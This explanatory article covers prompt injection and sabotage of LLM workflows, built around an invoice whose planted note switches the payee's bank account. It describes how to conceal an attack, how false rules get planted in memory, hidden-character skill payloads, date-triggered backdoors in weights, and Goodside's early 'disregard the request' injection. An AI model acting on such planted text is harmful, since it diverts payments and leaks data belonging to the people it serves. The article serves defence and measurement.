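# Prompt injection and sabotage in deployed LLM workflows

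## LLM workflows and the ways an attacker can subvert them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and writes more text. An LLM workflow is a repeated process in which a model reads inputs and produces outputs or actions, with or without a person in between. For example, a company might use one to read customer mail and draft replies, or to read bug reports and edit code. An attacker can interfere at many points, because much of what the model reads comes from outsiders, and other people built the model and the software around it. The subject here is deliberate subversion, not ordinary model error or a model that departs from its instructions unprompted.

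### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company makes garden furniture and buys its steel brackets from a supplier. Invoices arrive by email. A workflow reads each one, checks it against the purchase record and prepares a payment, which a clerk in accounts then releases. This morning, an invoice arrives for 2,000 brackets, totaling $5,000.

The model cannot open email itself. When it needs something from outside, it writes a tool call, a request for other software to do something, such as fetch a message or look up a record. The software around the model, called the harness, runs that call. The harness also stores the model's memory and assembles all of its input in the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each output.

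1. The harness opens the context window with the system prompt, the standing instructions for the job. The company's developer wrote it: match every invoice to a purchase order, pay only the bank account on file, flag any mismatch. Descriptions of the available tools follow, and the firm that sells the accounting software wrote some of those.
2. Next comes the task, "process today's supplier invoices", which the clerk typed.
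3. The harness adds notes from memory, for instance that this supplier bills freight separately. The model wrote that note in an earlier run after reading an earlier email, so the supplier is more or less its co-author.
4. The model writes a tool call to open the new email, and the harness appends the email and the text of the invoice. The supplier wrote both, or somebody using the supplier's name did.
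5. The model writes a call to look up the purchase order. The company's own buyers wrote the record that comes back, although one of them may have pasted the item description from the supplier's quotation.
6. The model searches the company's document store for the payment policy. Someone in finance wrote the policy, and anyone with edit rights to the shared folder could have changed it since.
7. The model writes a call to prepare the payment, giving the amount, the payee and the account, and adds a short summary. The clerk reads the summary and releases the money.

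By the last step, the context window holds text from half a dozen authors, and the clerk has seen almost none of it. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), designers usually treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as somewhere in between. The harness may put separators between the pieces, but the model still processes them as one sequence.

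A developer could fix the order of these steps in ordinary code and use the model only to extract the amount and the account. If the model instead chooses and makes a series of tool calls to reach a goal, it is an agent. Hostile text can falsify the payment or the summary in either design, but it can also make an agent take steps that nobody asked for, such as forwarding the purchase record to a stranger.

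### Prompt injection

Now suppose an attacker has added a note to the invoice that the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a new account. If the model copies the new account into its payment call, the attack has worked.

Prompt injection means getting a model to act on content from a source that has no authority over the decision. Wording alone doesn't determine whether content is an injection. Every honest invoice contains a request to pay, and the workflow exists to act on it. The supplier may state what it is owed, but has no authority to change, by email, the account that the company keeps on file. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send the completed report to a certain address. That request is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the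 user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that examines only the sentence containing the request can't distinguish these cases.

Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, and several of their examples use invoices. In one, the attacker's text (the payload) has the model report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. In another, the user asks only for a summary, but the payload has the model pay the bill. A payload can also take effect only if the user asks for payment, or tell the model to save a permanent rule that sends the attacker a copy of every future invoice.

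The false total and the switched bank account are both cases of task tampering, in which the attack corrupts a detail of the task in progress without replacing the task. This is probably the most troublesome kind of attack for a payments workflow. The clerk expects a payment to the bracket supplier and sees one, and the tools run in the right order. Only the account number is wrong, so a check on which tools the model used would not catch the attack.

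Injection is direct if the attacker types the payload to the model, and indirect if the attacker plants it in material that the model reads, as in the invoice attack. Jailbreaking is different from injection, although early writing often confused the two. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something that its maker's rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. In direct injection, the person typing is also hostile, but is trying to override the instructions that the application's operator wrote. In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, like the clerk in accounts, who may never learn what the email contained.

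The term "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with OpenAI's model GPT-3, posted examples in which he asked it to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt even after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed naming the attack after SQL injection, an old attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes that input as part of the command. The security firm Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection" in May 2022. In the same month, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible, which is the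 first known use of the term. Willison came up with it independently. Sending the command and the data to a database separately prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models were then built.

Goodside typed his own payloads, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can inject instructions without direct access to the victim's model. They placed instructions where an application would later retrieve them, and demonstrated the method against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. The routes they describe include web pages that a search returns, emails that an assistant processes, and text that an unsuspecting user copies from the attacker's site.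 They called this indirect prompt injection, and it is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025.

### Sabotage and the points of entry

Email is the most exposed way into a workflow, but attackers have others. Sabotage is deliberate tampering, by an outsider or an insider, with a part of the workflow: the model, its training data, the system prompt, the memory, the document store, a tool or a software dependency. Sabotage and prompt injection overlap. For example, an injected instruction in an email can sabotage the memory by getting the model to save a false rule there.

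*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) treated the system prompt, the user's prompt, memory and tools as separate points of attack. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) goes further down the supply chain and also asks who can reach each part and how long an attack takes to show. The table applies that approach to the bracket invoice. A skill, in the fourth row, is a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when a job needs it. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves.

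| Entry point | Who can reach it | What the attacker needs | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content (the email and its invoice) | Anyone who can send the company mail | Ordinary writing and some persistence | Usually in the same run |
| Document store (the payment policy) | Staff with edit rights; outsiders whose files the company imports | One document, worded so that a search will retrieve it | When a later search retrieves it |
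| Memory (notes on suppliers) | Anyone whose text the model reads before it saves a note; insiders with access to the notes | Text that leads the model to store a false rule | Often in a later session |
| Tool or skill (the accounting connector) | Its maker, or an intruder who gets into the maker's systems | The ability to publish or alter it; hidden instructions take little code | On first use, or after an update |
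| Software dependency (a code package inside the harness) | The package's maintainers, or a thief with their credentials | Programming skill and a way into the package | On installation, or at a time the attacker chooses |
| System prompt | The developer, the operator, or an intruder with their access | Little skill, since it is a text file; access is the hard part | From the next run |
| Training data | The model's developer, data suppliers, and people who publish text that the developer collects | Knowledge of how training works and a route into the data | After training, often only under a set condition |
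| Model weights | The developer, or whoever hosts or redistributes the model | Machine-learning skill and access to the file | At once, or only under a set condition |

Attacks that take more skill tend to reach more workflows. Almost anyone can send an invoice with a prompt injection in it. Greshake and colleagues noted early that prompt injection requires less technical skill than older attacks on machine-learning systems and almost no control over the model. Altering a model's weights takes expertise and access to the model, but the altered model can end up in every workflow that uses it.

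The "who" column also shows the limits of trusting a source. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which someone hid a command for the agent in a reputable skill file about security practice, using invisible characters. A user who checked where the file came from, or read it on screen, would have found nothing wrong.

Chu sorts attacks by the gap between planting and harm. The harm can be immediate, come later in the same session, or come in a later session, or the gap may not depend on sessions because the payload is in the weights or training data. When the model saves the false rule to memory, that day's log shows what looks like a normal note about a supplier. Weeks later the model reads the note and pays the wrong account, and that log shows what looks like a normal lookup. No single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. Tampering with weights or training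 data leaves even less evidence. It can install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word or date. A company can't find a backdoor by searching the model's memory notes, and researchers have trained models with backdoors that survived later safety training.

### What attackers want

An attacker's most familiar goal is to steal data. The bracket workflow has access to prices, bank details and correspondence with other suppliers, and an injected instruction could make the model attach any of it to an outgoing email. A second goal is to trigger unauthorised actions, such as paying a bill that nobody approved, changing a supplier's record, or running a command on the company's machines.

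Corrupted results get less attention than data theft or unauthorised actions, and may suit a patient fraudster better. The model reports that an invoice matches the purchase order when it doesn't, or leaves a complaint out of a summary, and a person then makes a bad decision in good faith. Denial-of-service attacks aim to stop the work. They could make the model reject every invoice or reason in circles until it runs out of budget. Data theft attacks confidentiality, unauthorised actions and corrupted results attack integrity, and denial of service attacks availability. Wang and colleagues classed 30 of their 37 attack papers under integrity, four under confidentiality and two under availability. Those counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are weak evidence of what criminals prefer.

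Many attackers also want to avoid notice. Chang and colleagues separate attacks that disrupt the user's task from attacks that preserve it. In the second kind, an agent told to send a report to a supervisor can also send it to the attacker, and the supervisor has no reason to suspect anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack competition that made concealment part of its rules. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A payload in a marketing email has the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

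### Two measures

Researchers measure a workflow's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and its usefulness by benign task success, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when no attack is present. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for reporting both. It is a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the banking section, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to another account. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated bank to determine whether the user got what they wanted and whether the attacker did. AgentDojo does not use a second language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

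An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what the tester counted as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates a strict count, in which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with every detail right, from a relaxed count that also includes botched attempts at the harmful action. A payment call missing one digit of the attacker's account number counts as a success only under the relaxed definition. The company loses no money in that case, but it would still want to know that its agent attempted the payment.

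The choice of denominator affects the success rate even more. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for formal judgement, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% if calculated over all attempts, as the organisers did, and 12.8% if calculated over only the submitted ones.

A tester can also count the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 5 in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, which gives a per-scenario rate of 32.5%. The per-attempt rate is a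 better guide to the risk from a fraudster who can send only one invoice, while the per-scenario rate is better for one who can send 200 under different names. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the target so well and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That is fair, but detection depends on somebody watching for repeated attempts.

Tests of a defence need to measure benign task success as well as attack success, because a workflow that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, includes a small AgentDojo test that measures both, with 32 ordinary tasks and two fixed attacks, meaning payloads written in advance that do not change in response to the defence. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32,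 a loss that few accounts departments would accept. With a different guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 ordinary tasks, so the loss was a fault of the first guard rather than an unavoidable effect of blocking attacks.

Some researchers combine both measures into one score. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, multiplies benign task success by one minus the attack success rate. The product is useful for ranking, but it treats the two kinds of failure as interchangeable. A workflow that completes every ordinary task but lets 20% of attacks succeed scores 0.8, the same as one that completes 80% of ordinary tasks and stops every attack. If the workflow pays invoices, the first version pays a thief in one of every five attacks, while the second leaves the clerk some invoices to process by hand.

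## What a long trouble-free record shows

Suppose the furniture company's workflow has processed 10,000 invoices, and nobody there knows of a misdirected payment. Most operators have this kind of evidence, a count of runs with no known failures. It is decent evidence of how the workflow handles the invoices it normally gets, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle one from a competent thief.

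### The rule of three

If a workflow fails with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000 runs. A workflow with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 10,000 runs without a failure.

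Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on the first 167 patients given a new agent finds no reactions. The upper bound on the new agent's rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known rate of the old one, so the report doesn't show that the new agent is safer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons the same warning, at a time when some of them were reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommends the formula for more than 30 cases.

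The bound is a worst case, and Winkler and colleagues object to using it as an estimate. They prefer to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the data came in, and then update it. If the doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky, the same 167 patients bring the upper bound down to 0.11%. Priors that supposedly express no opinion can give upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of the usual ones a statistician picks. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of the rule's bounds, as an operator might do for a workflow with many parts, makes the result even more pessimistic.

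A company could get a figure lower than 0.03% if it had good reason to trust the workflow beforehand, but such a reason seems hard to find in the case of attacks. In a working draft on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to secure an AI agent completely, and he counted any input from a third party, which would include invoices, as potentially malicious.

Software engineers worked through the same problem in the early 1990s, for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will fail before it has run for that long again. By this reasoning, 10,000 invoices processed without failure would justify only even odds that the next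 10,000 will be too. This is consistent with the 0.03% bound, though it sounds much less reassuring.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software whose acceptable chance of failure was one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. An accounts department can tolerate a far higher failure rate, so it needs far fewer runs. But those runs must still be representative of future ones, and they no longer are once someone attacks the workflow.

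### Why an attacker breaks the rule

Littlewood and Strigini describe reliability predictions as a sophisticated form of extrapolation. Such predictions work only if the observed failures arose in much the same way as future ones will. Strictly speaking, a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another, and in 1993 engineers had no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

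Faults that show up often get fixed first, so the ones left in a program after long use are rare. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much total testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. An ordinary user can ignore a fault like that, because it takes an unlikely combination of inputs to set it off. But an attacker chooses the inputs, and can set off the fault as soon as he finds the right combination.

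*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts most engineering, which deals with things that go wrong by accident ("Murphy's computer"), with security engineering, which deals with a computer that gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Its examples are cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers establish who is at the other end. A protocol may have only two to five messages, so it looks easy to get right. Needham had helped design one that was published in 1978, and it took 17 years for someone to discover that a third party could relay messages between the two sides and pass himself off as one of them. A flaw in another protocol went unnoticed for 12 years. Honest computers could have used either protocol every day without exposing the flaw, because they had no reason to send the messages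 an attacker would.

### What a clean record says about attacks

A little more algebra shows how much a clean record can tell an operator about resistance to attack. Let a be the share of runs that contain an attack, s the chance that an attack succeeds, and d the chance that somebody notices a success. Leaving ordinary mistakes aside, each run produces a known failure with probability a·s·d, and the chance of a clean record over n runs is

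(1 − a·s·d)^n

The table compares two workflows over 10,000 runs each, using illustrative inputs rather than measurements. Half of all attacks succeed against the fragile workflow (s = 0.5), and one in a thousand succeeds against the robust one (s = 0.001). The last column gives the ratio of their chances of a clean record, which is how strongly such a record should shift an operator's belief towards the robust workflow.

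| Share of runs attacked (a) | Chance that someone notices a success (d) | Chance of a clean record, fragile | Chance of a clean record, robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.999% | 1.005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.67% | 99.0% | 147 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 90.5% | 99.98% | 1.1 |

If one run in a million contains an attack, 10,000 runs will probably contain none. Either workflow would then have a clean record, so the record barely helps to tell them apart. Someone who began with even odds on which workflow the company had should now be 50.1% sure that it was the robust one.

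A long trouble-free record is strong evidence of robustness when attacks come once in a thousand runs and someone notices every successful one. The fragile workflow faces about ten attacks, and about five should succeed. It has less than a 1% chance of a trouble-free record, so the person who began with even odds should now be over 99% sure of having the robust workflow.

With d at 0.02, the fragile workflow still faces about ten attacks and about five succeed, but there is about a 90% chance that nobody at the company notices any of them. The record then looks perfect even though the thief has five payments or five copies of the supplier list. A perfect record should therefore raise the operator's confidence only from 50% to about 52%.

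The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. A clean record bounds the product a·s·d at 3/n, so the bound on s alone is 3/(n·a·d). With frequent attacks and perfect detection, that bound is 30%. In the other two cases it exceeds 100%, so it does not constrain s. Even under the favourable conditions, a workflow in which one attack in five succeeded would have about a 14% chance of a clean record, so the ratio of 147 rules out a very bad workflow but does not show that this one is very good.

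The formula also treats attacks as independent, which they often aren't. If one person sends the same text ten times and it fails each time, the company learns little more than it would from one attempt.

Of the three quantities, d is probably the easiest to overestimate, because it depends on what the attacker wants. If a payment for brackets goes to a thief, the real supplier will eventually ask for its $5,000. That makes d fairly high, but the complaint may take two months to arrive, so the most recent two months of invoices shouldn't count as clean yet. If the attacker only wants a copy of the company's prices, no supplier goes unpaid, so nobody complains. A company could therefore have good evidence that its payments haven't been diverted and know almost nothing about whether data has been stolen through the same workflow.

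### Why past runs may not count

The table keeps a, s and d fixed, but in a real workflow they change, some of them because the record is good.

Attackers turn up when there is something to take. *Schneider on Security* contrasts them with other causes of failure in computer systems. Lightning strikes and stray particles hit chips at rates nobody controls, and operators' mistakes depend on their training, but neither responds to incentives as an attacker does. A company will usually start a workflow on small invoices, with a clerk reading each one closely. After 10,000 clean runs, it might raise the payment limit and let the workflow release payments by itself. This change gives attackers a reason to target the workflow, but the company has justified it with a record from a period when they had little reason to.

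Attackers also share what works. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the main computers were busy overnight. The encryption did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could write someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and take money from that person's account. He taught the trick to other criminals, and after at least two trials and some bad publicity the bank had to change its system. However long the bank's earlier record was, it could not have shown what would happen once the trick spread.

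Language models make such sharing easier. In his 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger points out that a few vendors supply most of the market, that attacks often transfer from one system to another, and that every model reads ordinary language. A payload that works on one company's invoices may work on thousands of others' with only the name changed. So a company gains little by pooling its record with those of other firms that use the same model. Even if a hundred firms had a million clean runs between them, their records wouldn't be independent evidence, because one new payload could end them all in the same week.

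An attacker can design sabotage to stay dormant until a chosen date. Rehberger imagines a backdoor trained into a model so that, on certain days, it uses its tools to run hostile code on the user's machine. If the first of those days is 1 July, every run up to 30 June will be clean, however many there are. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but here the rate is zero until the trigger appears. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate makes testing harder even without an attacker, because the tester must estimate the rate separately for each point in time. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, writing about the subversion of computer systems as a tool of warfare, described the defender's basic problem as proving that no malicious artifice is present. A long trouble-free record can't prove that.

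The system changes too. The vendor replaces the model, the developer rewrites the system prompt, the accounting firm updates its connector, and the memory gains a note or two every day. Littlewood and Strigini examined the mildest case, in which an engineer repairs a known fault. Even then, the repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be. They saw only one way to regain confidence, which was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. An engineer would need to know how similar the two versions are before counting the old one's record as evidence for the new one, and they doubted that anyone could measure this.

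If the company changed its model 400 invoices ago, it is safest to count only the invoices since then. The upper bound is then 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times the bound for the full 10,000. The earlier runs surely count for something if the change was small, but nobody can say how much, and a small edit to a prompt doesn't necessarily make a small change in which instructions the model will follow.

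### Normalisation of deviance

A good record affects the people who run a workflow as well as their calculations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for when a group comes to accept breaking its own rules as normal. The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Data had shown erosion outside the safety standards in colder temperatures, but earlier flights had returned safely, and managers repeatedly found reasons to continue.

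Rehberger sees the same process in companies that use language models. They know a model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can write part of its input, so other software should check that output before anything acts on it. But a team leaves out a check to meet a deadline, and nothing bad happens. The shortcut becomes the usual way of working, and people eventually forget why the check was needed. He blames competition and the wish to save money more than any single reckless decision. Vendors contribute by shipping agents with insecure defaults and a warning that the agent may compromise the user's machine.

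The essay is an argument from analogy, and Rehberger did not measure how often companies behave this way. The analogy is imperfect because NASA had physical evidence of damage from earlier flights, whereas a company with an undetected injection problem may have no warning. It can also be reasonable to spend less time on checks after thousands of correct results. If the clerk's only job were to catch misread amounts, 10,000 correct invoices would be a good reason to check fewer of them.

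The clerk was also the person most likely to notice an attack. Skipping the review therefore lowers d in the formula, which makes the next 10,000 runs more likely to look clean whether or not anyone has robbed the company. If people read the absence of known attacks as evidence of security, the cleaner record becomes a reason to cut the remaining checks, even when everyone is acting in good faith.

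An industry can misread a clean record just as a company can. When Willison linked to the essay in December 2025, he said he had worried for some time about whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm and made headlines.

### When a record is good evidence

Operating records can still be useful in the situation described in the middle row of the table. If a workflow reads mail from a public address, people will try to attack it. Suppose the company identifies 300 attempts to change a supplier's bank account, can tell reliably whether each one worked, and finds that none did. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of such attacks, which 10,000 quiet runs don't provide. The company could also send the attempts itself, in which case it knows exactly how many there were. Either way, the result covers only attacks like those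 300, and a determined attacker who keeps revising his text may do much better.

A record is also good evidence about ordinary error, as long as the work stays the same and somebody checks the results. Misread totals and mismatched purchase orders occur at some rate whether or not the company is worth attacking, and 10,000 checked invoices without one put that rate below about 0.03%. Littlewood and Strigini, though pessimistic about aircraft, accepted that engineers could often make accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

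Invoices are well suited to this kind of measurement because a company can replay old ones overnight, much faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers could reach even the one-in-a-billion standard for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing, and a system with one input a day about 16 months. But they also mention that someone has to determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

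A company may also care less about how its workflow would fare under attack than about how much money it is losing, and the record puts an upper limit on the losses the company has noticed. At $5,000 an invoice, a failure rate of 0.03% costs at most $1.50 per invoice on average. A small firm that nobody has tried to attack might reasonably use that figure for this quarter's budget. But the figure is a poor basis for removing the clerk or raising the payment limit, because either change alters the conditions that produced it.

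### What to log

To learn about s from a record, an operator needs separate evidence about a and d, and needs to know which system the record describes. A log that contains only completed and failed runs has none of this. For the invoice workflow, a useful log would include:

- Every attack that a person or a filter finds, including the ones that failed, along with the number of runs that contained outside material. A filter that silently deletes suspicious mail also deletes the company's best evidence about how often anyone attacks it.
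- How far each attack got, including any payment call to a thief's account that a later check stopped.
- The results of planted errors. The company can slip false account numbers into prepared payments, hold back the money, and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches one in fifty, d is about 0.02 for that kind of attack.
- Confirmation from outside the workflow, such as the supplier's own statement that the money arrived, with the date. The model's summary can't serve as this confirmation, because an attacker may have written it.
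- The versions of the model, system prompt, tools, memory and documents behind each run, so that the company can start a new count when one of them changes.
- The text that entered the context window and the source of each piece. The company has to keep this long enough to connect a false note in memory with a payment made weeks later.
- What the workflow could do at the time, including its payment limit and whether a person reviewed the result.

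Companies also need a record of their monitors' alarms, and a long quiet period can mislead them here too. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The bound seemed cautious, but it made the alarm look less credible than it was. A company whose monitor goes off for the first time after 13,000 quiet runs could make the same mistake and dismiss a real alert.

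With such a log, an operator can replace "it has never failed" with a claim someone else can check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The furniture company might report that from March to June, with one model and one system prompt, it identified 300 attempts to switch a supplier's bank account and knows of none that succeeded. It might also report that its clerks caught 45 of 50 planted account changes. Taking d as 0.9 gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the success rate of such attempts. The claim doesn't cover stolen price lists, a backdoor set to trigger in July, or the new model the vendor plans to release in August.

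## Why models confuse orders with data

A hostile invoice can redirect a payment because a language model receives all its input through the same channel. The harness labels the developer's rules, the clerk's request and the supplier's email as different kinds of text. But the model treats them differently only because its maker trained it to, and that training sometimes fails.

### One sequence of tokens

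Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The system prompt, the clerk's request and the invoice become a single list of numbers. The model uses the whole list to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats. It produces a payment call the same way, so any earlier token can affect the call, including those from the supplier's invoice.

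The harness marks where each piece begins, using special tokens that mean roughly "the developer's instructions start here" or "a tool returned what follows". A careful harness also prevents a supplier from typing these tokens into an email. But a marker doesn't restrict what the text after it can do. The model learned what the markers mean from examples, and developers reward it for following the system prompt over the user, and the user over anything a tool returns. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as training models to "reliably prioritize the most trusted instructions". The model only tends to follow this order, and an attacker can look for text that weakens the tendency. If a thief adds a line to the invoice that resembles a message from the developer, the model may treat it as one, although the real marker is missing.

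The model must use the invoice's amount and order number when it makes the payment, but not the new account number. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by training it to ignore the invoice. Nothing in how the model is built separates the parts of a tool call that the document should determine from the parts it shouldn't.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which has a complete fix called the parameterised query. Suppose the company's website lets visitors look up orders by supplier name. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and the database interprets the command without using the name. If a visitor types a command to delete every record, the database only searches for a supplier with that text as its name.

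*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He had seen many people experienced in web security assume they were alike. The fixes for SQL injection and several other old attacks work because the machine already handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, extra training and labels around untrusted text are all attempts to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concluded that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

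SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and safe defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers now add language models to most applications believing that a similar fix exists.

This argument applies to current models. Someone may yet build a model that handles instructions and data separately, but it would not necessarily protect the bracket payment. A parameterised query prevents a visitor from rewriting the command but doesn't check whether the input is true, so if the visitor enters a false account number, the database stores it as entered.

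### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

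Hardy explained that the compiler had some authority from the company and some from the customer, with no way to keep the two apart, so it used the company's authority to do what the customer had asked. The code that wrote the output had been correct, and became unsafe only when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. Simple checks didn't help much. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning output to the whole directory would have blocked people who were entitled to write there.

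His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. The compiler would never need to look up a file by a name somebody typed.

In the invoice workflow, the model is the deputy. The company lets it prepare payments, and the supplier's text helps determine which ones. David C points out that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler could use the right authority for each file once engineers gave it a way to do so. A model would have to trace its choice of account number back to the text that prompted it, and it can't do that reliably. So David C advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to reconsider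 using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Hardy's remedy still works for the tools around the model. If the payment tool accepts only a reference to a supplier's record, and ordinary code fetches the account number from that record, the model cannot enter a thief's account number, whatever it has read.

### Two definitions of the attack

A common definition of prompt injection is instructions hidden in data. It fits Goodside's translation trick and suggests an obvious defence, which is to find and remove the instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* puts more emphasis on deception, classing the attack as social engineering in which a third party misleads the model, though still with a malicious instruction. The broader definition is based on the source's lack of authority over the decision and doesn't require an instruction.

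Genuine invoices contain instructions too, such as to pay within 30 days or to quote the invoice number, and a workflow that removed them would handle invoices badly. A thief could also write, in the supplier's name, that the company's finance director agreed on Tuesday to use the new bank account. If the model accepts this claim, the thief gets the money even though the claim contains no instruction.

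*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the similar case of an email asking for a travel refund that the department head has supposedly approved. The right response depends on whether the department head did approve it. A defence that stops the agent from relying on any outside content would also make it ignore a real approval.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to the actions of agents. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A doctor, for example, may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory considers who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. Many known attacks on agents falsify one of these five features.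 A line in an invoice that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false condition.

The broader definition is harder to apply. A filter can search an email for instructions, but checking authority requires information about who at the company may change what. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that reasonable people sometimes disagree about the norms.

### An argument that some errors must remain

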